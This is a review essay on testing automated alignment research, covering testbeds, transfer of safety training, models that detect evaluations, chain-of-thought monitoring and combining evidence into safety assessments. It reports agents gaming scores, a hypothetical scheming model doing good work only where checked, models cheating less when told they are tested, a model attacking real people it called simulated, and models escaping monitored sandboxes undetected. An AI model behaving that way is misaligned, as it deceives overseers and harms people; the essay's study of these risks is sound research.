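The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by overfitting to one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

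They then applied the methods to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to larger models, often from a different family. The table gives Chen and colleagues' results.

| Failure | Safety gap closed on the agents' benchmarks | What was new in the withheld benchmark | Size of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventures | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive | 4.5 times |
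| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent using tools | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Another family of attacks | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A regulation not used before | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from the same benchmark | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2 times |
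| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pushback in conversation | 2 times |

For each of the ten failures, the method that scored best on the agents' benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. Some withheld benchmarks differed from the originals more than others. Resisting instructions hidden in a tool's output is a new kind of task, whereas unseen games from the same benchmark are much closer to what the agents had already optimised for.

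Chen and colleagues used the withheld benchmark again to choose among the leading methods for further testing. Because the benchmark had informed that choice, it was no longer a clean test, so they evaluated the chosen methods with Petri. In this open-source tool, one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the tested model's worst behaviour. The chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every kind of failure and at almost every conversation length, including on the larger models.

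### Several benchmarks instead of one

Chen and colleagues checked whether the variety of benchmarks had made the difference. They had one team work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it widened the gap by 11.9% on a second benchmark and closed only 2.0% of it on a third, so almost none of the improvement carried over to prompt injection in general.

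They repeated this on jailbreaks with three teams, each working on a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but on the benchmarks it hadn't seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero. These experiments are direct evidence for tuning on several testbeds, because a team with only one couldn't have told from its own score that the improvement didn't carry over.

More optimisation on the same benchmarks brought little further improvement elsewhere. For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by their scores and audited four from different points in the ranking. On deception, where lower audit scores are safer, a method near the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the audit score improved far more from the bottom to the middle than from the middle to the top. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that four methods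 per failure are too few to show that the gains stop, but a team could reasonably audit several good methods instead of only the top one.

The researchers caught less cheating in this experiment, which may mean that the agents cheated less often. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the flagged attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, and one such attempt reached the top three in its ranking. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that other agents might.

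### A frontier model and a score made of proxies

Chen and colleagues also ran a trial on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic compares this with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, after full production training.

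This was a new search on the frontier model, so it doesn't show that a method found on small models would transfer. The trial also had no withheld test. Sonnet 5 optimised its training data against a Petri audit of the ten failures, and the 65% comes from the same audit. That figure is the best of more than 50 attempts, so it probably overstates the improvement a little. The comparison with the released model is narrow, because production training is meant to achieve many things that the audit doesn't measure.

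The larger difference from the April experiment is what the scores measure. In weak-to-strong training on mathematics, each solution is right or wrong, and researchers calculate the PGR by checking the model's verdicts against an answer key. There is no comparable answer key for whether a model is deceptive. A benchmark can record whether the model says something false in a few hundred invented situations. People hope that this predicts whether it will deceive in real use, but they have no record of its future behavior to check the prediction against.

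Experiments on still larger open-weight models showed how such a proxy can go wrong. Agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The submission with the highest safety score reached 48, while the best acceptable one reached 22. Chen and colleagues rejected the top submission because it made the model too ready to refuse harmless requests. They had expected this and measured refusals separately, but they would have missed a side effect that nobody thought to measure.

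The test of general abilities had a similar limit. On five of the ten failures, the chosen method lowered the model's score for following instructions by 9.5 to 12 points. These losses passed the test because, with 200 questions, it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. The version of their paper on Anthropic's site says an objective benchmark determines whether a fix works. The other version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate. Fixing a measure in advance stops researchers from choosing a more favourable one later, but it doesn't make the measure correct.

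### Training good behaviour in one field

Two OpenAI studies tested a different kind of transfer, measuring how a model trained on good behaviour in one setting behaved in others. This corresponds to training a model on a testbed rather than using the testbed to choose a technique.

For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness and caution about risk. In one, a user asks whether a medical study the model cited earlier really exists, and the model should retract the claim if it can't verify it. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, and the model was rewarded according to how well it met them.

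The clearest test of transfer replaced 5% of a model's normal reinforcement learning data with conversations of this kind, all about health. The comparison model had the same amount of training on only the normal data. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, as was one of the two declines. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.14 to 0.40, although none of the health conversations involved code.

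Two control experiments help explain the result. In the first, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained on conversations about every subject except health and science. The model still improved on health evaluations, so the transfer also worked in the other direction. In the second, they used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits. The model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits improved its results on seven. The gains therefore depended on what was rewarded, not just on exposure to difficult conversations.

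The other study, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), found almost no transfer. It tested *midtraining*, an extra stage between a model's initial training on text and its later reinforcement learning. The model was about the size of o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model. One copy was trained on 230,000 fictional documents about AI systems that behave well, a second was trained on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, code and reasoning, without any safety training.

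| Type of test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions close to the documents | The copy that read about good behaviour did best, and the one that read about bad behaviour did worst |
| Questions drawn from an AI safety textbook | The same order, with smaller differences |
| Conversations | The two copies that had read documents were mostly alike, and both did as well as or better than the third |
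| Tasks for agents, such as impossible coding problems | No significant difference on average |

Judged by the first test alone, midtraining would have looked like a success. The conversation results were also odd, because stories about bad behaviour did no harm and on one benchmark helped more than stories about good behaviour. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets of documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, whether the AI characters behaved well or badly. They tried only one collection of documents and call the results preliminary, so other kinds of midtraining might carry over better.

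### What separated the successes from the failures

How similar the subjects are doesn't explain these results. The health training carried over to code, while EM posterior brought no clear gain when researchers moved it from one set of chat preferences to another.

The weak-to-strong methods' results are better explained by whether the signal each method relied on was still present. The method that did harm on code needed good answers from the untrained strong model and didn't get them. EM posterior needed strong preferences from the untrained model, and Sonnet 4's were weak. Researchers can measure how strongly a model prefers one answer to another without true labels, so a short check on the production data beforehand would have predicted trouble. Such a check can rule out a method but can't show that it will work, because a model can have strong preferences and still be wrong.

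The variety of the tuning data also mattered. The agents that worked on one jailbreak or prompt injection benchmark found methods that didn't carry over, while those that had to improve on several found methods that did. The health study used only one subject, but its data was still varied because the conversations covered many traits and situations.

Among the methods that trained behaviour directly, the order of training may matter. Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed their conversations into reinforcement learning and tested the model afterwards. In the midtraining study, a long period of reinforcement learning followed the training on documents and affected behaviour more than the documents had. But the studies also differed in other ways, including whether the model was rewarded for behaving well or only read about it, so they can't show which difference was responsible.

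An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same model both kinds of training, each before and after the main period of reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive further training. Jagadeesh and colleagues did train their model to give bad medical advice, and its behaviour outside medicine worsened much less than a comparison model's. But the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, so the resistance may have come from reinforcement learning in general.

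## Models that can tell they are being tested

A testbed score predicts how a model will behave in the target domain only if the model behaves the same way when nobody can check its answers. This condition is hard to meet because a capable model can tell string theory from alignment research by reading the question, and it has probably read enough about both fields to guess which answers people can verify.

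### Why more testbeds don't help

Suppose a model is scheming, and flawed alignment research would serve its hidden aim. The case against trusting its testbed scores goes as follows:

1. Every testbed has known answers, because researchers couldn't score it otherwise.
2. The model can infer from the subject that somebody probably knows the answers.
3. Bad work on the testbed risks exposure, while good work makes developers trust the model and the technique.
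4. The model therefore does good work on the testbed and scores as well as an honest model would.
5. In the target domain it expects no such check, so it can produce research with flaws that the overseers will miss.

The model doesn't have to be certain about any of this. Suppose it gains 1 unit from bad work that nobody notices and loses 9 if somebody catches it. If the chance of being caught is *q*, bad work has a positive expected value when (1 − *q*) > 9*q*, which means *q* is below 10%. A model that puts *q* at 80% in string theory and 2% in alignment theory would behave well in the first field and badly in the second.

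Adding testbeds doesn't solve the problem, as Bayes' rule shows:

odds of scheming after a good score = odds before × P(good score | scheming) / P(good score | not scheming)

If a scheming model always scores as well as an honest one, the fraction is 1 and the odds never change. If it occasionally slips, clean results lower the odds that a model is scheming, but only a little. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, a schemer would reveal itself on 5% of testbeds, and an honest model never looks like a schemer. Ten clean results in ten fields lower the 10% to about 6%. This is the same problem as in Goodman's puzzle about emeralds, since every clean result fits both "this model works honestly" and "this model works honestly where people can check".

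Using the testbed only to choose a technique largely avoids the danger of an honest model that predicts human beliefs, but it doesn't protect against scheming. A scheming model could influence the choice by working hardest under the techniques that would constrain it least. Holding back extra measurements in the target domain allows testing there, so the subject matter no longer gives the model a clue that it is being tested. But Greenblatt expects that models will probably know what kinds of measurements people could be holding back.

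### Two cases, each with its own test

Radhakrishnan responds by evaluating each technique under two opposite assumptions. The first is that no model is scheming, in which case the test is sandwiching with held-out answers. The second is that the most capable models are scheming in whatever way most damages the technique. For this case, one team makes copies of the model that try to undermine the technique, and the team that proposed the technique has to show that it still performs well with those copies. Researchers still need known answers to measure its performance, but they no longer depend on the model to reveal its bad behaviour.

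Radhakrishnan conceded that the second test is probably too severe on many weak-to-strong techniques. Some of them read a model's internal activity, so the opposing team can't attack them unless it is allowed to reshape that activity. A real scheming model probably couldn't reshape its own internals to the same extent, so the test would make these techniques look much less robust than they are. The test also assumes that researchers have learned little about how training shapes a model's behaviour, though learning this is the aim of weak-to-strong research. Radhakrishnan didn't see how to become confident that weak-to-strong techniques would work on scheming models, but didn't consider this a fatal problem.

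Researchers then have to weigh the two results. Suppose technique A has a PGR of 0.8 without scheming and 0.2 against the hostile copies, while technique B has 0.6 and 0.5. With a weight *w* on the scheming case, A's average is 0.8 − 0.6*w* and B's is 0.6 − 0.1*w*, so B is better when *w* exceeds 0.4. A developer who expects much greater harm from a scheming model should switch to B at a probability of scheming below 0.4.

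### What models do when they suspect a test

Most current evidence comes from safety tests, which give a model a chance to misbehave, rather than from testbeds with known answers. It is still relevant because it shows whether models act on their guesses about a test.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

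*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. In contrast, all six models it studied did worse in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the test or an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. This may explain why peralice's added line worked, since it also named what the benchmark measured. A model can therefore behave differently in a test because it has misunderstood the test, without scheming, and a testbed score can be too low as well as too high.

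A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people unconnected to the exercise while stating that they were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people or organisations.

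*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), AISI's October report on the incident, also tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. It recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party, and how often the model stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated | Main reason given when it stopped short |
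|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
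| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked, but they were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the later models are better aligned or better at recognising tests. The last two rows have the same score, apparently for different reasons, and GPT-5.5 might attack if the practical obstacles were smaller.

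Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated, because Mythos 5 described real people that way. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is weaker evidence.

Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident in simulation, adding more and more evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. With enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in every run, even with 16 such additions. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would cause harm. The researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they lacked the training details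 needed to confirm this. A technique that gets a model to answer a testbed's questions truthfully may therefore have little effect on what the model does over a long research project.

Neo Research found that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly as much as US models in a few months, as Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models.

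Hiding the signs of a test is also difficult. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an agent that AISI ran in a sandbox after trying to conceal where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

### How much visible reasoning still reveals

Much of this evidence comes from reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. AISI's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) finds that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than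 AISI had expected.

The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 gives the report's main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

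AISI also had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

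OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the change to ordinary progress. Models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing out the steps, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models scale.

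This makes it less reassuring when a model in a testbed doesn't write that it suspects a test. Mythos 5 wrote about a possible alignment test in 2% of runs, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but a model can evidently recognise a test far more often than it mentions one.

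### Would better elicitation also prevent deception?

Greenblatt doesn't expect testbeds to work for scheming models and is more hopeful about *AI control*, which uses safeguards meant to work even when a model is trying to get around them.

In the 2024 talk, Leike argued that solving *elicitation* (getting a model to apply its full ability to a task) would also solve much of the problem of deception, or at least help a lot with it. This sounds like the opposite claim, and Leike invited the audience to disagree with it but gave three reasons for it.

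Developers use models to reward and monitor other models. If bad behaviour is easier to detect than to produce, a monitor working at full ability should catch an agent of similar size. The sandbox results don't refute this, because the monitor in those tests couldn't read the agent's reasoning and may not have been working at full ability. But access to the reasoning isn't always enough. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident at the company, because the model's reasoning would have offered a justification for its actions, though an invalid one. The monitor may also be scheming. If it is, a high score on known answers doesn't show that it will report what it sees in the target domain.

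Leike's second reason is that a model using all its abilities on a task has none left for plotting. Leike acknowledged that a model could wait and turn against its developers only on rare occasions, but replied that it would still have to spend some effort on every task deciding whether to act. That effort is probably small. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its results were fabricated, but still pursued difficult attacks. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything down can presumably also notice that a question is about alignment without writing that down.

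The third reason is the most convincing. Developers who are good at elicitation could train a model to deceive them as well as it can, see whether their defences catch it, and improve the defences if they fail to. This is similar to Radhakrishnan's test with hostile copies, and in both cases the artificial schemer may not resemble a real one. But it avoids the main weakness of ordinary testbeds, because researchers know that the model is trying to deceive them.

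Leike's claim and Greenblatt's are compatible. Leike describes what would follow if developers had solved elicitation, while Greenblatt is concerned with how they could tell whether they had. A scheming model can show its full ability on every testbed and withhold it in the target domain, so developers can't tell from testbed scores alone whether they have solved elicitation.

### What a test report should disclose

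Readers of a testbed result can judge this risk only if the researchers publish more than the score. They should report:

- whether the result assumes that the model isn't scheming, and what evidence supports the assumption;
- how often the model wrote that it was in a test, how often it identified the test when asked afterwards, and whether the researchers read its full chain of thought or only a summary;
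- whether the model can tell testbed questions from target questions, and how accurately it guesses which ones people can verify;
- what the model thought the test was measuring, since a wrong guess can change its score;
- separate scores for runs in which the model voiced suspicion and runs in which it didn't;
- how many runs ended in refusal and which models the researchers left out, as AISI did when it excluded GPT-6 Astra from its replays of the July incident because the model too often suspected a simulation;
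- how the technique performed against models built to undermine it, and whether their builders could alter the models' internals.

Outside evaluators can publish these details only if the developer allows it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement with OpenAI under which six Apollo researchers will spend four months inside the company studying whether its models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. The agreement lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of that work.

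## When the target has no known answers

Suppose a company has somehow ruled out scheming, its models are trying to do good alignment research, and its oversight techniques did well on every testbed. It still has to decide whether its next model is safe to release, and it has no known answer to check that decision against. Bowkis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that automated research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken answer even if no person or model meant to mislead anyone.

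### From experiments to a safety verdict

Their argument concerns a chain of models. Each model works with human researchers to produce an *overall safety assessment* of the next one, which estimates the probability that the new model isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the new model. A misaligned model that passes will therefore help assess its own successor.

Two steps in producing the assessment are especially hard to supervise, and Bowkis and colleagues class both as fuzzy tasks. Researchers can't safely give a model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to measure proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real question. They also have to combine many such results into one probability. A company that trusts an overconfident safety assessment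 may deploy the model before anyone finds the error.

Human alignment research has the same weakness, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be ones reviewers miss. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes much of current models' misbehaviour to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. AI systems can also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, a research agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name the model being tested can read.

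### Ten studies that share one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails together. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters.

Suppose researchers start with a 20% probability that the model is scheming. Every study gives a reassuring result. If a study's main assumption is true, an honest model is twice as likely as a scheming one to produce that result. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case a scheming model produces the result just as often as an honest one. If *n* studies all rely on the same assumption, their results divide the odds of scheming by

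1 / (0.9 × (1/2)ⁿ + 0.1)

If each study has its own assumption, and these are true or false independently, the results divide the odds by

[1 / (0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1)]ⁿ ≈ 1.82ⁿ

| Number of reassuring studies | Probability of scheming, separate assumptions | Probability of scheming, one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

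If ten studies share an assumption, treating them as independent would put the risk at about 1 in 1,600, when it is really about 1 in 40. Testing the assumption would help far more than adding ninety studies of the same kind, which would barely reduce the risk. A reviewer who checked the ten papers one at a time might find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in combining them as if they were independent.

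Studies can share errors because AI researchers built on the same model have the same weights and training data, human reviewers have similar biases, and papers borrow each other's methods. Comparing papers in pairs won't reveal every dependency. If two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the results match, any two of the three outcomes are independent, but together they determine the third. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

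Researchers could base the assessment on a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine. But the assessment would then depend on the judgement of whoever chose the papers, probably an AI system, since there would be thousands to read.

### What a mathematics testbed leaves untested

In mathematics, if ten lemmas are true and a theorem follows from them, the theorem is true, even if one person proved all ten by the same method. Debate suits this structure because it breaks a claim into a deductive argument, and the judge can settle a dispute by checking the disputed step. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no oversight method that handles this satisfactorily. A technique could therefore get a perfect score on mathematics without having to combine dependent probabilities, the step most likely to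 go wrong in a safety assessment.

To test that step, researchers need known outcomes with shared causes, such as past elections. Suppose polls give a candidate an 80% chance of winning each of ten states. If the polling errors are independent, the chance of winning all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the same error affects every state, that chance could be close to 80%. A forecaster could be well calibrated on single states and still get the combined probability badly wrong, and the results of many elections would show this.

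Fuzzy tasks that need long thought and also have answers people agree on may be hard to find for a testbed. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reports that the company's scalable oversight research focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 without making much progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks the researchers had labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so their techniques had little to improve. If that is right, the labelled tasks differ importantly from the target, because interpreting a body of experiments surely does take reasoning.

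### The parts that people can check

Much of alignment research is easier to check than a safety assessment. Leike points out that researchers can already measure progress in several areas, using performance gap recovered (PGR) for weak-to-strong generalisation, automated audits for the behaviour of finished models, and automated attacks for safeguards. Where no such measure exists, they could write detailed grading criteria and revise them whenever a model finds a way to exploit them.

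Chen and colleagues chose their ten alignment failures because public benchmarks could measure them, and they contrast this work with the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. To compare their AI agents with human researchers, they collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the agents had an advantage, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning AI method was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

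Work that looks crisp can still involve judgement. An agent that searches for misbehaviour has to decide what to look for, how to construct the test and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. One commenter on Leike's post argued that every long piece of research involves such choices throughout, so people can't isolate the fuzzy part and check only that.

A different reply is that evaluating research is easier than producing it. A reviewer can notice a missing control without being able to design the experiment. Leike adds that developers only need a model about as good at alignment research as they are, and that they will be able to follow its work because it is in their own field.

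How much this helps depends on what people are evaluating. *Alignment research requires strong consequentialist reasoning* includes a comment arguing that although behaviour is usually easier to evaluate than to generate, motives are much harder to evaluate. A model with bad motives may choose outputs that manipulate the evaluator, which makes its behaviour hard to judge too. Even without bad motives, each of the ten papers above would pass a careful review on its own. Carlsmith also notes that human researchers still disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

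Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research, which supplies fuzzy tasks with known outcomes. This is probably the closest available testbed, but it leaves out the questions the field has not managed to settle, where judgement may be least reliable.

### Judging the output or the process

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. If professors write a string theory textbook, a reader can check its contents or ask how the professors wrote it and whether they are competent and honest. People usually do some of both. Researchers trust a colleague's paper partly because they have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, but they have less evidence of this kind about an AI system.

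Testbeds test the model and technique used to produce a safety assessment. A good score in string theory is evidence about both, but it doesn't show that a particular assessment is correct. Carlsmith describes the underlying problem as predicting generalisation from areas where people can judge the output well to areas where they can't. Evidence about a model's internal workings can also help with this prediction.

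The two kinds of evidence can be combined. Suppose testbeds suggest that 70% of the assessments a company produces in a certain way are sound, and that reviewers approve 90% of sound assessments and 60% of unsound ones. The probability that an approved assessment is sound is then

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 78%

If reviewers also approved 90% of the unsound ones, their approval would provide no further evidence, and the company would have only the 70% figure from the testbeds. The reliability of that figure would depend on how closely the testbeds matched the target.

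Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* also relies on generalisation. Researchers can confirm that an agent's abilities extend to new work by testing it on tasks held out from training. Clymer argues that an agent whose abilities don't extend to complex tasks isn't yet catastrophically dangerous, so developers should plan for agents whose abilities do. They then need a reason to expect the agent to aim at the truth on work nobody can grade, as it did on work people could grade.

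Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, because people are fairly good at judging it. Developers could then use it to run many experiments on oversight, generalisation and interpretability before they trust AI with conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI alignment researcher as good as the best human experts without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. But he accepts that the safety case for such a system is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine varied evidence into one estimate of risk. The problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe therefore arises even under this plan.

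### When testbeds run out

Even the best process evidence needs some domain where people know the answers. In 2023 Greenblatt guessed that suitable domains would become hard to find once models were "moderately superhuman". Greenblatt roughly placed this level more than three standard deviations above the mathematician John von Neumann, if human measures of intelligence make sense for AI. Greenblatt was openly unsure of this and did not derive it from data.

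Work in mathematics in 2026 suggests that the limit depends on who or what supplies the answers. Scoring by experts is already becoming difficult, and physicists have corrected their own reference solutions after a model disagreed with them. Machine-checked proofs and predictions of future experiments don't depend on experts in this way, so ground truth for these tasks may remain available well beyond the level Greenblatt had in mind.

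But Greenblatt was talking about domains very similar to the target. A proof checker can't determine what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. The testbeds that most resemble conceptual alignment research rely on expert judgement, so we may run out of them soon after models overtake the experts, earlier than Greenblatt guessed.

How much this matters depends on the capability of the models developers intend to rely on. *How do we more safely defer to AIs* (2026) argues that handing over safety work is safest when AI systems are only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate it. Testbeds would then need to remain useful only until the handover. However, the post also says these systems must be competent at messy conceptual work with little or no feedback, and good testbeds are scarcest for that kind of work.

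### Measurements held out in the target domain

When no similar domain is left, researchers can look for evidence in the target domain. Greenblatt's version of this uses redundant measurements of the same outcome. Suppose a company trains a model to repair security flaws and measures each repair in five ways: a test suite, an automatic scanner, a log of blocked attacks, a review by another team and a trial attack by hired experts. It trains the model on the first three and holds back the other two. If all 200 repairs look successful on the first three measurements, but the review and trial attack show that 30 flaws are still open, at least 15% of the apparent successes were false. The company can learn this without knowing the right answers in advance, but it still has to find out whether the model tampered with the first three measurements or just made mistakes that they missed.

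The held-back measurements are informative only while nobody trains against them. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes this distinction for tests that try to detect misaligned models. When developers use a test only for validation,

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

If half of the models a company could produce are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 67% chance of being aligned. In the post's own, much worse case, only 1% of the models are aligned, and a pass raises the chance to only 2%.

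Training against the test changes the fraction in this formula, because it rewards models for passing and a misaligned model can learn to pass without becoming aligned. If aligned and misaligned models both end up passing 99% of the time, the fraction is 1 and a pass gives no evidence of alignment. Discarding a model that fails and training another from scratch doesn't have this effect, provided the developers don't use the test result to decide what to change. In practice they will be tempted to use it, and each adjustment they base on it makes the test slightly less informative.

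Held-out measurements can also share a blind spot, as the ten studies did. All five measurements in the example would miss a type of flaw that nobody has discovered. The method needs an outcome that can be measured in several independent ways. A repaired program can be, but no scanner or log records whether an argument for a model's safety is sound.

### Critiques with human rulings on local errors

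Another substitute for an answer key is a search for mistakes. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) count an answer as correct if no opposing model can convince a judge that it contains an error. A person who could not verify a fifty-page proof may still be able to check whether one step follows from the step before it, or whether a proposed counterexample refutes a lemma.

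They tested this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on 44 areas of mathematics:

1. Each model wrote one question per area and answered it, which gave 352 questions.
2. The other models tried to find fault with the question and the author's answer. If any objection held up, the question was dropped.
3. The other seven models answered the questions, giving 2,464 answers, and the question's author either accepted each answer or pointed to an error in it.
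4. The two models could debate a disputed point for up to five turns each, and the models not involved then judged it. If they disagreed, a person with a master's degree or PhD in mathematics or computer science made the ruling.

An objection could claim that an answer was wrong or that it left out steps needed to check it. The human rulings took about 90 hours in total. Marro and colleagues then estimated each model's strength β and each question's difficulty θ from the results, using

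P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − β))

The ranking agreed well with three conventional competition benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. The estimates correctly predicted 92% of outcomes on questions left out of the calculation, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common outcome.

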